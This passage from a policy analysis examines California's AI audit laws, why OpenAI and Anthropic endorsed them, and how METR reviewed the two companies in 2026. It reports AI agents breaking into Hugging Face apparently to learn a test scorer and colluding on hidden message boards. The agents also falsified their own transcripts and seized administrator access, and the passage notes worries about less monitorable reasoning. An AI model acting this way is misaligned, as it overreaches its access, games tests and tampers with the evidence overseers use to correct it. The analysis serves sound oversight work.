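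Bauer-Kahan argued more directly for outside auditors, telling CBS News that the public cannot expect industry to "simply grade its own homework". Her law still allows developers to assess themselves, but it sets rules for any outside auditors they choose to use.

Newsom then said the scale of the technology called for "sustained action from every level of government" and that the federal government had to produce "robust, national regulations that match the urgency of this moment". McNerney was blunter, saying Washington was "unable or unwilling" to act.

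Newsom and OpenAI made nearly the same request for federal rules on the day of the signing, but they may have disagreed about what should happen to state rules. OpenAI wanted federal law to replace state rules on frontier risks, whereas Newsom asked for action at every level of government, which is hard to reconcile with states no longer regulating those risks. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would have given him the national regulations he wanted, but it might also have overridden the laws he had just signed.

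## Why the companies backed the bills

OpenAI published its reasons for supporting SB 813 but gave none specific to AB 1405. Anthropic seems to have published no reasons for supporting either bill, so its motives can only be inferred from timing and its proposals elsewhere. OpenAI's stated reasons may also differ from its actual motives. What either company told legislators or Newsom's office in private is unknown.

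### Where the two companies agree and differ

Both companies say AI is advancing too quickly for voluntary promises to be enough. Lehane wrote in September that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules for managing frontier risks", and Anthropic had made a similar complaint in 2024. Both prefer federal rules but support state laws in the meantime, and both want outsiders to examine the largest developers.

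They disagree about which outsiders should do what, and about what happens when the findings are bad.

| Question | Anthropic's June framework | OpenAI's June blueprint | SB 813 and AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must test the most capable models? | A qualified third party, private or governmental | CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing center | Nobody |
| What do private organizations do? | Assess the risks and publish a review | Audit compliance every year and periodically assess research and security | Whatever a developer hires them to do, within the rules for auditors |
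| Could the government block a release? | Eventually | No, it could only recommend changes | The laws give the state no such power |

The companies' disagreement over blocking releases narrowed a little in September, when Lehane wrote that governments should set "shared safety bars for when and how development should slow or stop". He did not say whether a regulator would enforce these bars, which would resemble Anthropic's proposal, or whether each company would apply them to itself.

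Because the California laws leave both disputes alone, OpenAI and Anthropic could endorse the same two bills without either conceding anything to the other.

### Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI do not seem to have taken a public position on either bill, and it is unknown whether they lobbied privately. The Assembly committee's July analysis of SB 813 names none of them as a supporter or opponent. Anthropic was the only developer on the Senate's final list in August.

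Trade associations opposed the bills, but OpenAI's endorsement went against its own association's position, so an association's letter doesn't reliably show what a member thinks. The closest evidence of Google's position comes from Massachusetts, where The Information reported that Anthropic had disagreed with Google and OpenAI about a bill requiring frequent outside evaluations.

### Concern about risk

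Lehane attributed OpenAI's change of mind to a jump in capabilities. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reported that the company had already paused some internal work on its Astra model, which it thought might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. OpenAI said its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". These are the company's own accounts, and it had good reason to look careful a month after its agents broke into Hugging Face, but pausing work is a greater sacrifice than endorsing a bill. Anthropic has a longer record of concern, having asked for outside auditors in 2023, when its models could do far less.

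Neither law will have much effect before 2028, so the laws offer almost nothing to people alarmed by the models due next year. After that, they will help only if a developer chooses to hire an auditor.

One possible reason is that good auditors are scarce and a profession takes years to build. Miles Brundage founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026 to promote outside audits and develop standards for them. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, noted that few people have both the technical and the governance knowledge, and that AI companies hire many of them away with lucrative offers. Brundage wants to build mixed teams from accounting firms, cybersecurity testers, safety nonprofits and universities, and to have them ready before a crisis. On that view, 2026 is not too early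 to start working out who is competent to audit.

Lehane came close to this argument when he said time was running out to build safeguards before AI outpaces the institutions that govern it. But he didn't apply it to the two audit bills, and Anthropic has not publicly done so either. Concern about risk explains fairly well why both companies want a supply of competent auditors, but less well why OpenAI came to support SB 813 only after the bill had been scaled back.

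### A template for Congress

OpenAI also said that California could help set the rules for a national system of independent assessment. According to the Assembly committee, SB 813 shares the IVO concept with the federal draft by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan. Under that draft, a federal center would license IVOs, set their qualifications and conflict-of-interest rules, and discipline those that broke them. SB 813 gives GovOps much the same work, so congressional staff could borrow the bill's tests of independence or its grounds for ending a designation.

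But Congress did not need California to supply the idea. The federal draft appeared in June, before SB 813 took its final form, and already went further than SB 813. Under the draft, the federal center would receive the audit results and could refer problems to the US Attorney General.

OpenAI's timetable also fits poorly with this reason. Lehane wanted Congress to act before it adjourned in December, about a year before California's criteria are due. If Congress met that deadline, it could copy the text of SB 813 but couldn't learn from how California applied it. However, OpenAI may well have expected Congress to act later, in which case California's experience could help.

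The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* was skeptical about which states OpenAI wanted Congress to learn from. OpenAI backed safety frameworks and protections for young people, but had said nothing about the criminal sanctions Florida's attorney general proposed that week, which included a power to suspend an AI company from operating in the state. The Next Web also pointed to Leading the Future, a political action committee that campaigns against state AI rules and is funded partly by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It acknowledged that Brockman gave his own money, not OpenAI's. It concluded that the two positions are consistent if the principle is "which state rules, not whether".

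The charge of selective support seems right, but it is milder than it sounds because nobody supports every state law. A few days' silence about Florida is also weak evidence. OpenAI's own June blueprint is more telling. In it, the company favored outside scrutiny but opposed giving the government a veto over releases. SB 813 fits that preference, unlike a power to suspend a company.

For Anthropic, this explanation is only an inference. In its June framework, Anthropic recommended standards and perhaps licenses for evaluators, which SB 813 partly supplies. But it also wanted Congress to leave state laws in place unless the federal law was at least as strong as Anthropic's proposal. It may have seen the California laws as worth keeping, whereas OpenAI hoped Congress would replace them.

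### Laws that ask nothing of developers

Both laws assign the work to auditors and GovOps, so OpenAI and Anthropic could get credit for supporting AI regulation with little burden on themselves.

This is probably not the full explanation, because both companies have also backed laws that place obligations on them. They endorsed the Illinois law, which requires annual audits, and OpenAI (2026) backed the child safety audits in SB 1119. It is less clear that OpenAI would have welcomed a compulsory frontier audit in California, since it did not include audits in the changes to SB 53 that it requested in August.

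The bills placed no burden on Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI either, yet those companies apparently said nothing about them. The lack of burden therefore cannot fully explain why OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported the bills.

The companies may also face greater burdens later, because the new laws weaken one of the main arguments against compulsory audits. A more demanding proposal, the Assure Act, followed within three months. Washenko (2026) reported on 7 December that the act would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies and extend California's AI rules to more companies and to the development of models. OpenAI and Anthropic could have foreseen such a proposal. Their response to it will be better evidence of their views than their support for two laws on voluntary audits.

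### An advantage over smaller rivals

Darren Kimura, chief executive of the AI control systems company AI Squared, made the best-known version of this argument in Fortune when discussing OpenAI's request for stricter monitoring and security rules under SB 53. Developers would need staff, technology, internal policies and review committees, and Kimura said the expense would fall on "independent model developers, smaller upstarts". The result could be a regulatory "moat" around established companies. But he also thought the protections might be necessary even if they had that effect.

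The Next Web made a similar case about OpenAI's proposals to Congress, arguing that a well-resourced laboratory already does everything on OpenAI's list. It said that, as federal law, the list would become a "compliance floor that a large company steps over" and that a smaller one needs a whole department to reach. The Next Web overlooked that companies can stop doing these things when competition gets fierce, which is one reason to require them by law. Anthropic gave that reason for supporting SB 53.

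OpenAI knows that compliance costs small companies more relative to their size. Quiroz-Gutierrez pointed out that OpenAI wrote in its 2025 letter to Newsom, "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot". OpenAI also said then that consistent federal rules would "level the playing field for start-ups". A critic could take this as proof that OpenAI knew which companies stricter rules would hurt.

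OpenAI replies that frontier rules should exempt startups altogether. Lehane wrote that they should cover only a handful of well-resourced laboratories, not small developers or researchers working far from the frontier. He also said federal rules should not entrench incumbents or be used to regulate open models, which anyone can download and run. These assurances are easy to give, but the existing laws mostly match them. SB 53 requires only companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework, so an early-stage company does not have to comply. Kimura's objection would become much stronger if the state extended the rules to smaller firms, a possibility he raised. The Assure Act would cover more companies than current law does, though not necessarily startups.

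Neither critic was writing about the duties in SB 813 or AB 1405, and those laws impose no obligations on developers, large or small. Any barrier to competition the laws created would have to come from the market. Brundage told Kahn that business customers, insurers and investors might all start to demand audits. If they do, a startup that cannot afford an audit could lose a contract, even though these laws do not require one.

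Large developers could also use the working groups that advise GovOps to influence what counts as a good audit. Startups are among those the agency consults "as appropriate". If the criteria reflect how the biggest laboratories already test their models, those laboratories will pass audits more easily.

The audit bills could eventually favor large companies, but no public evidence shows that this is why OpenAI or Anthropic endorsed them. Their most important rivals are also large, and Google can pay for an audit as easily as they can.

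### The clause on lawsuits

SB 813 offers developers one direct benefit, which is that a qualifying audit counts as relevant in a lawsuit over harm. Only a company that has paid for such an audit can use this rule, so it favors companies that can afford one.

The benefit is far smaller than the one McNerney first proposed. Suppose a careless developer's model helps a criminal shut down a hospital's computers, and the hospital sues the developer.

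- Under the March 2025 text, a certified developer would have won unless the hospital proved intentional misconduct. The Senate Judiciary Committee's April 2025 analysis called this "near total immunity".
- Under the May 2025 text, which CalMatters summarizes, the court would have presumed that a certified developer took reasonable care. The hospital would have had to produce evidence to the contrary.
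- Under the law Newsom signed, the court makes no presumption. The developer can point to its audit, the hospital can explain why the audit doesn't matter, and the judge or jury decides.

Developers could probably have made the same argument without the clause. The Consumer Attorneys of California, who opposed the 2025 bill, told the Judiciary Committee that courts already consider whether a company followed industry standards. If they were right, the clause mainly saves a developer from arguing that its audit is relevant.

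The clause refers to an audit that "has been performed" and does not require the developer to have passed it. The hospital's lawyers could also use the same audit to show that the developer knew its controls were weak and did not fix them.

Legal protection is unlikely to have been the companies' main motive, given the bill's history. When SB 813 offered near-total immunity, its registered supporters were Fathom and 21 individuals, and the committee's list of organizations included neither OpenAI nor Anthropic. Both companies endorsed the bill only after McNerney had removed the immunity and the presumption. Anthropic's June framework had also opposed presumptions of this kind for companies that complied with federal rules.

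OpenAI's motives are slightly harder to judge because it testified that spring for an Illinois bill containing a liability shield, which it later disowned. Lehane's post did not mention the California clause. The Assembly committee said McNerney had accepted the clause and other amendments in response to "further stakeholder feedback", but it did not name the stakeholders, so it is unknown whether either company asked for the clause.

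### Support from people who work on audits

Several supporters of SB 813 had more to gain from it than the AI companies did. Fathom, the bill's sponsor, told the Judiciary Committee in 2025 that probably only a handful of organizations had the expertise to certify AI models, and counted itself among them. Eticas, whose business is auditing algorithms, was on the July list of supporters. These interests are a reason not to treat auditors' support as a neutral judgment of the law, though they don't make the supporters' arguments wrong.

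Brundage's position is more independent, but not entirely. AVERI says it does not want to conduct audits itself, but its funders include Fathom and the AI Underwriting Company, an insurer that writes AI standards and wants auditors to check compliance with them. Brundage bases his argument for outside audits on what he saw at OpenAI, where nobody forced the company to work with outside experts. SB 813 does not change that. AVERI was not among the organizations registered for or against the bill in July.

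Encode had wanted the Legislature to help appoint the planned commission so that no single branch of government would have undue influence over safety standards. It still supported the bill after McNerney removed the commission, so it evidently thought vetting auditors was worthwhile even without state standards.

In its 2025 analysis, the Judiciary Committee warned of a "race to the bottom" in which private certifiers could lower their standards to win clients. The danger is smaller now because a lenient IVO can no longer sell protection from lawsuits, but it remains because IVOs will still compete for paying clients.

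### Public trust after the summer's incidents

Gizmodo called the laws "AI industry-approved" and presented the signing as Newsom's answer to public alarm over Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. The label is a fair warning that the laws had industry support, but the industry was divided. Two developers had endorsed the bills, while several technology trade associations had opposed them. Gizmodo also mistakenly said that SB 813 created a standards commission, so it missed the stronger argument that the companies had accepted very little.

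Fortune suggested that OpenAI's request for a stricter SB 53 could help it show regulators and investors that it favored safe development after the Hugging Face break-in. The same motive could apply to the endorsements. Lehane wrote that a technical lead will matter little if people and governments do not trust AI enough to adopt it, and he called strong safeguards part of the infrastructure for widespread adoption. Trust is therefore one of OpenAI's stated reasons for wanting regulation in general, but it is an inference that the company hoped to repair its own reputation by backing these bills.

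The summer's events did not create the two companies' support for audits, though they could have made both keener to be seen supporting them. Both companies had endorsed the Illinois audits by May, two months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic endorsed the California bills before Coxon resigned. Meta does not seem to have endorsed either bill, although The Next Web reported that its models had also accessed or tried to access outside systems during testing.

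For OpenAI, the incidents probably had more to do with the timing and tone of the announcement. Lehane covered all four California bills in a long public post, rather than sending Newsom a short letter about each. The post also described OpenAI's new safeguards and promised to slow or stop development when the risk was unacceptable. OpenAI said that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement until it is safe, which The Next Web called "a commitment to nobody". An outside auditor could make such promises more credible by checking whether the company keeps them, but under SB 813 OpenAI can choose whether to hire one.

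Anthropic had a more specific reason to want California's trust. StateScoop reported that state agencies had gained access to Anthropic's Claude tools, and that California had recently tightened its oversight of companies seeking AI contracts. A supplier benefits from good relations with its customer, especially when GovOps, the agency that will vet auditors, also houses the state's Department of Technology. No public evidence shows that this influenced Anthropic's endorsement.

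## How the companies dealt with outside reviewers, July to December 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic had both given access to METR, a nonprofit evaluator, months before they endorsed the California bills. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI of the risks from AI agents that developers use internally. Google and Meta apparently took no position on the bills, so a company's willingness to give METR access is weak evidence that it will support state rules for auditors.

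The second half of the year was a harder test, because by then models from both companies had broken into other organizations' systems.

### METR's six days at OpenAI

OpenAI agreed to an investigation on 29 July, eight days after it disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August, gives an unusually open account of the investigation's terms.

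The investigators had seven questions to answer, covering the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, any concealment, any collaboration, and whether the test the agents were taking had contributed. OpenAI asked for the last question and chose the period, 26 June to 13 July. The investigators could not assess how training had produced the behavior, whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, or whether its planned fixes would. The scope also excluded agents' use of unauthorized message boards since May and their compromise of more of OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July.

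METR had recently published its idea of a full investigation, in which investigators would trace the misbehavior to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's countermeasures dealt with the causes. This could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder. OpenAI agreed to something closer to the quick first inquiry that METR thought could establish basic facts.

Within those limits, the access was good and improved over time. OpenAI first planned a single two-day visit and supplied about 285 transcripts, which it picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. When METR pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited the team back twice and provided 1,196 transcripts selected by a broader search. The investigators ended up with about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the agents' main message board, and they spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not pull data from OpenAI's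 systems themselves or query the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had also closed to its own researchers.

METR found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, mainly, it seems, to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. The agents had also experimented with falsifying their own transcripts, and METR found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. This complicates future audits, because the system under examination can tamper with the evidence. METR thought it unlikely that agents had altered the message board but couldn't rule it out, since they had gained administrator access by 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the board.

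Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments a model processes), far more than the three investigators could read. They had agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis, using about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. Some of the agents on the message board had also run on Sol. METR warned that its analysis agents made mistakes it did not catch for some time, and that their biases probably affected its impressions. A model from another company might have given a more independent analysis, but using one would have sent OpenAI's confidential transcripts to a competitor.

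OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. It limited quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, and METR paraphrased the rest. METR said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions apart from what METR noted in the text.

METR was an unpaid reviewer, but it evidently had a concern similar to a paid auditor's worry about the next contract. It wrote in a footnote that it depends on good relationships with developers and did not want to discourage them from inviting investigators in future. It said these considerations "impacted judgment calls" in the drafting, editing and redaction, though it stood by its findings.

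### Senator Blumenthal's complaint

On 9 September, the day OpenAI endorsed SB 813 and AB 1405, Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) wrote to Sam Altman about reports that OpenAI had "restricted independent auditing" of the incident. He cited a New York Times article reporting that OpenAI had dictated the terms, allowed data from only one week and limited other access. Researchers had since found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's.

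Blumenthal asked whether OpenAI had denied METR and Redwood anything they requested, whether it had given them data about the German site, and whether they had unrestricted access to the relevant logs for the whole operation. He wanted answers by 24 September.

METR's account supports much of the complaint. OpenAI set the dates, and although the agreed period was eighteen days, virtually all the data came from the last seven. The investigators had no transcripts from the later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure. But METR also described OpenAI as very forthcoming and said it had shared more data on request. OpenAI seems to have cooperated well within limits it set itself. The German posts are an example of why those limits mattered. OpenAI researchers had told METR that the models had been improvising message boards for months, and METR could report this but not investigate it.

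Blumenthal's other concern was GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched on 3 September and described as "less monitorable". METR's investigators had relied on chains of thought, the text a model generates as it reasons, to work out why agents joined the attack. According to Blumenthal, safety researchers, including some from the Hugging Face investigation, had warned that technical changes in Astra could make such work harder. If so, an auditor would learn less even if a company handed over all its records.

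The senator concluded that independent audits should be mandatory, as they would be under his Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The California laws that Newsom signed the same day would not have given METR any additional days of data.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three break-ins by its own models. A month later, it said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it was planning an independent review of its incidents by METR. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff gathering transcripts for METR came across a set that an earlier automated search had missed, and found a fourth break-in among them. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar severity. This one example suggests that an audit can be useful before the auditor reads anything,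 because the company has to get its records in order.

In September, Dario Amodei also promised to give outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. They would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training methods and the finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

Six METR employees received Anthropic equipment, workspace and access to its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Their access began in October. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic kept the right to require some redactions but cannot veto METR's conclusions. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was also working with SecureBio and Accenture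 as evaluators and was in early discussions with Hugging Face.

METR's next review came out in October, five days after that announcement, but did not result from the new access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) used only Anthropic's internal risk report from August as evidence. The reviewers worked under older terms that let Anthropic redact or veto the review. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers made only minor changes after its feedback.

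Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm through misalignment, which means pursuing goals their developer did not intend. Jurkovic and colleagues thought this was probably right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

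They had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public report, and these made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The "low risk" verdict depends on a limit that Anthropic is working to remove, so it is less reassuring than it sounds. In May, METR (2026) had already reviewed an earlier Anthropic report, on the risk from models that automate AI research, and had likewise accepted the conclusion while finding the evidence inadequate.

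In November, METR reviewed the risks of automated research again, this time with much more access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

A companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), looked at how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions, disclose that they depended on redacted material, and list important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

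METR published everything it wanted to in October, when it had little access, but had to redact most of its best evidence in November, when it had deep access. Some redaction is unavoidable, because an evaluator with deep access will see information that competitors would want. But METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which is when other experts would most want to see it for themselves.

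Cotra, one of the investigators at OpenAI, had warned about this problem in September. Writing in a personal capacity, Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the science did not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing". Companies do not make standardized claims about loss of control that an auditor could confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might undermine human control. Researchers cannot develop such methods if everyone has to rely on private judgments.

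Gyges (2026), a harsher critic, argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was not, because it was too close to the company, it had too few staff, and Anthropic could revoke any authority it had. METR itself had disclosed that some of its staff had "strong social ties" to AI company employees and that it shared a research center with some of them.

Gyges wrote before the autumn reviews. Those reviews weaken the first charge somewhat, since METR publicly called Anthropic's evidence inadequate and questioned whether its models were still below a warning threshold. They don't answer the last charge, because METR works at Anthropic by invitation, unlike a bank supervisor, whom the bank cannot dismiss.

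### The reviews under SB 813's criteria

METR needed no state designation for any of this work. Its August investigation and October review were probably not covered AI audits, because METR was examining agents' behavior and an argument about risk rather than compliance with state law. But an organization like METR is an obvious candidate for IVO status, and the statute already lists the minimum that GovOps must consider.

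| Feature | OpenAI, August | Anthropic, October | SB 813 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | None, but about $400,000 in free credits | METR's standard policy is to take none | Allows market rates, but not fees that depend on the result |
| Access | About 1,300 transcripts and nine researchers | The internal risk report | Sets no minimum |
| Scope | Seven agreed questions; OpenAI chose the dates | One section of the risk report | Sets no rule |
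| Company's power over publication | Redaction | Redaction and veto, neither used | Sets no rule for reviews of a developer |

Both reviews would meet the payment requirements. Nothing in METR's account suggests that OpenAI tied the credits to the findings, and SB 813 would even have let METR charge a fee. METR's technical expertise would probably satisfy GovOps, though the agency might reasonably ask how an applicant checks the work of its AI agents.

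METR's independence is more doubtful. GovOps must consider whether an applicant has any operational dependence on the company it assesses. METR could analyze OpenAI's transcripts only as fast as OpenAI allowed, though the company raised that limit tenfold during the investigation. At Anthropic, the embedded team now uses the company's equipment and offices. It would be a mistake to count either arrangement against METR, although a strict reading could. Working on the client's premises is often the safest way to review confidential information, and Illinois expressly lets developers require it. GovOps would do better to ask whether the organization could survive losing the client's cooperation.

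SB 813 requires GovOps to consider whether an applicant identifies and manages its conflicts of interest. METR identifies its conflicts with unusual candor. Conflicts are harder to manage when they involve friendships or a reviewer's hope that the company will ask for another review after a future accident. AB 1405's test for covered AI audits might be stricter, since an auditor with a serious conflict must decline the work.

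The law doesn't regulate most of the conditions that determined how much these reviews could find. An IVO could accept a narrow set of dates, a single document and a veto over publication without violating the statute. GovOps could treat a veto as incompatible with independence when it writes the criteria, but it doesn't have to. AB 1405 requires an auditor to record material gaps in its access, but only in a report to the client. METR already discloses more publicly about scope and redactions than either law requires.

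Neither company's conduct fully matched its own proposals. Anthropic's June framework generally allowed evaluators to publish anything except confidential material, but the October review was still subject to a veto. The November terms came closer to the framework. OpenAI's June blueprint called for outside assessments of developers' security and internal use of models, but in July it kept its safeguards and planned fixes out of METR's investigation. OpenAI could fairly reply that its own inquiry was still under way and that it was unusual to bring in outsiders so early.

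### Auditors by 31 December

On 29 September, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Anthropic described one commitment as a pledge to work with "independent external auditors or evaluators". On 3 December, the White House said that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by the end of the month, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The six companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI.

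This arrangement places more demands on developers than California does, but it is not legally binding. It also includes Google, Meta and xAI, which had apparently stayed silent on the state bills. The companies will have to choose their auditors a year before GovOps's criteria are due, so they cannot rely on the state vetting that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed. The minimum standards for companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January, so some auditors may start work before they know which standards to apply.

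Anthropic had a head start because it had already named three evaluators in October. METR may not count as an "auditor", because it mostly judges risk and does not work for a fee. OpenAI accepted the same deadline. METR's August investigation would probably not meet it, because it was a one-off study of a past incident.

### The federal bills in December

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) described three major proposals before Congress as of 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, so they pose much less of a threat to SB 813 and AB 1405 than the July version of the FRONTIER Act did.

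OpenAI had told that bill's sponsors in September that it could support independent assessors. But in its June blueprint, it wanted the government's testers to make recommendations, without the power to block models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, a requirement Altman had gone to Washington in June to oppose. OpenAI could therefore support a bill's outside assessments but oppose the bill because it required approval for releases.

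The third proposal, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. This would be much closer to bank supervision than Anthropic's arrangement with METR is, because Anthropic could not end the government's access. Amodei's comparison to bank supervision would make it hard for the company to object to the principle.

Anthropic's position on federal law became less clear after its draft bill leaked. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thought the draft was better than the FRONTIER Act in some respects and worse in others. He did not think it was clearly better than passing nothing, given how much state law it would have preempted. Nathan Calvin of Encode objected that the draft seemed to set an extremely high bar for the government to block a model.

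Amodei replied at length and, according to Mowshowitz, accepted that Anthropic could have handled the draft better but stood by its overall record. He also wrote that the company had argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than the one that passed. If that version included the audits, Anthropic must have argued for them in private, because its public endorsement in 2025 did not ask the Legislature to restore them.

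### GovOps before the laws take effect

SB 813 takes effect on 1 January 2027, so GovOps had no duties under it yet in December. AB 1405's registry is not due until 2029. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, a California State Senate news item on McNerney's official website, says the state must certify organizations by January 2028, but SB 813 requires only the criteria by then.

The same item draws attention to the $400,000 in credits, and GovOps will have to decide how to treat such help. If it lets IVOs accept free computing from the companies they assess, a developer can influence how much of the evidence an auditor can read. If it forbids this, an investigation like METR's could cost the auditor hundreds of thousands of dollars in computing, on top of staff costs. SB 813 would let an IVO bill the developer for the computing, but a nonprofit that refuses payment, as METR does,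 would have to find the money elsewhere.
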